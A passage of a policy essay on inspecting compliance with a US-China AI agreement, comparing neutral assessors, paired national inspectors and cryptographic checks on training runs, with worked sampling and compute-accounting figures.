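The best safeguard against leaks is to limit what inspectors can see and pass on. Harack and colleagues think that people walking through a data centre, using only their own senses, would learn little beyond what they came to check, such as the layout and the number of chips. Reading code or training data is much riskier. For that, they propose a human assessor who works inside a neutral data centre, sees only what the inspected side has agreed to show, and sends out a single yes-or-no answer on whether that side complies with the agreement.

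Afterwards, the assessor might be barred for some years from working for any government or leading AI company. Harack and colleagues also suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their service, so that they can do less sensitive work while their restrictions last. Assessors would have to be paid well, given what AI companies offer. A yes-or-no answer is also hard to question, so this arrangement would suit a few very sensitive files better than a whole inspection.

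### Pairing inspectors from both sides

An inspection team could pair an American inspector with a Chinese one without creating a new profession. Both would examine the same evidence at the same time, and each government would hear the result from someone it had chosen. Each inspector would also find it harder to quietly overlook a problem, because the other might report it.

The risk of theft is at least as great with a rival's inspector as with a neutral one. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that US officials have accepted and amplified industry reports that Chinese developers steal American models. Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance. But each government would know whom the other's inspector worked for and could restrict that person's access accordingly.

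Deadlock is a more serious objection to pairing. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a Chinese inspector could hold up an American training run by declining to sign. Chips would sit idle at great expense while the two governments argued, and an American inspector in China could retaliate. If the agreement only required declarations, the developer could keep training, but the pair might produce contradictory reports. Each government would believe its own inspector, as the United States and Russia did in their dispute over the INF Treaty.

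Scher and colleagues consider the training itself dangerous, so a delay partly serves their purpose. Governments that wanted AI development to continue would need a way to end one. An inspector who refused to sign could have five working days to identify the missing evidence or the rule that the developer had broken. The neutral lead would then decide whether the objection was justified. If it was not, training could go ahead, and the report would include the objection. An inspector could still obstruct the work by raising repeated objections, but the lead could record the pattern, and each government would know that the other could obstruct in the same way.

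This would not help if the governments disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, though inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The talks had other problems too, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement should therefore fix the number of visits, and the size of discrepancy that counts as a violation, before inspectors arrive.

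### Checks that each side can repeat

Inspectors would have less to argue about if each government could repeat the important measurements itself. In the system that Harack and colleagues describe, equipment in the developer's data centre would record the data passing between computers during training. It would calculate a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from each piece of data and send only the codes to the other side. The codes don't reveal the data, but they would no longer match it if the developer altered it later.

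After the run, the developer would load its full records into the neutral data centre, where computers would check them against the codes. Scher and Thiergart suggest verifiers then rerun part of the declared work on hardware both sides trust. For the American developer in this example, each government could choose its own random sample. If a rerun gave a different result, either government could request another without relying on the inspector who first reported the problem.

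A modest sample can expose large-scale cheating. Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of the segments in its records, and rerunning a false segment always reveals it. A government that checks 100 randomly chosen segments has a 0.6% chance of missing all the false ones (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the developer has falsified 1%, that chance rises to 37%, and the government would need to check about 300 segments to bring it below 5%.

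The two governments must also know that the developer hasn't left out a run entirely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding up the computing power used in all the declared work and comparing it with an estimate of the total from instruments such as power meters. If a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, the developer has 72 million chip-hours to account for. If the checks confirm what the developer did with 70 million of them, the remaining 2 million are too few for a forbidden run that would take 10 million. The calculation doesn't cover chips in undeclared data centres.

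These checks would change the kind of people a team needs. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the hardware matched its description, check it again after repairs, and make surprise visits. But much of that work could be done by an experienced data centre technician and wouldn't require one of the 200 people who can interpret a frontier training run. The team could then reserve its few experts for investigating discrepancies.

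The main objection is that the tools aren't ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Harack and colleagues knew of no existing system that could let a developer prove exactly what it had done while keeping its work secret. They added that repeating a training computation exactly might be difficult. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post by David (in Somerville) published on 1 December 2026, also concludes that nobody could deploy the technical tools today. David, who is not an expert in the field, thinks that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

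The tools themselves could also leak secrets. War on the Rocks warns that even a narrow stream of data could show how often a developer runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Better AI might later extract more from stored data than anyone expected when the developer handed it over. The inspected side would therefore want to see exactly what the other side had collected and kept, but it is uncertain whether any system could guarantee that against a determined government.

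Scher and Thiergart reply to the first problem that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could begin by counting chips, sealing equipment and watching cameras, then hand each task to a tool once both sides trusted it. Trust would depend partly on who built the tool, since China would have good reason to suspect a device designed only by Americans. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both American and Chinese authors, discusses how the two countries could pursue research on verification that both would trust. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States speed up work on such technology now, before the country needs an agreement.

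Technical checks suit questions with measurable answers, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. They can't show whether a developer's managers would stop a dangerous project, so an agreement that covered safety practices would still need people to interview staff and read internal documents.

The mixed team looks like the best choice for a first inspection because it is the only one of the three solutions that could work within months, provided Washington granted the licences. The governments should begin training neutrals at the same time, because in the example only four people might be acceptable to both sides as lead, deputy and reserve. If two of them took other jobs, the team would have no neutral reserve and nobody to spare for a second inspection.
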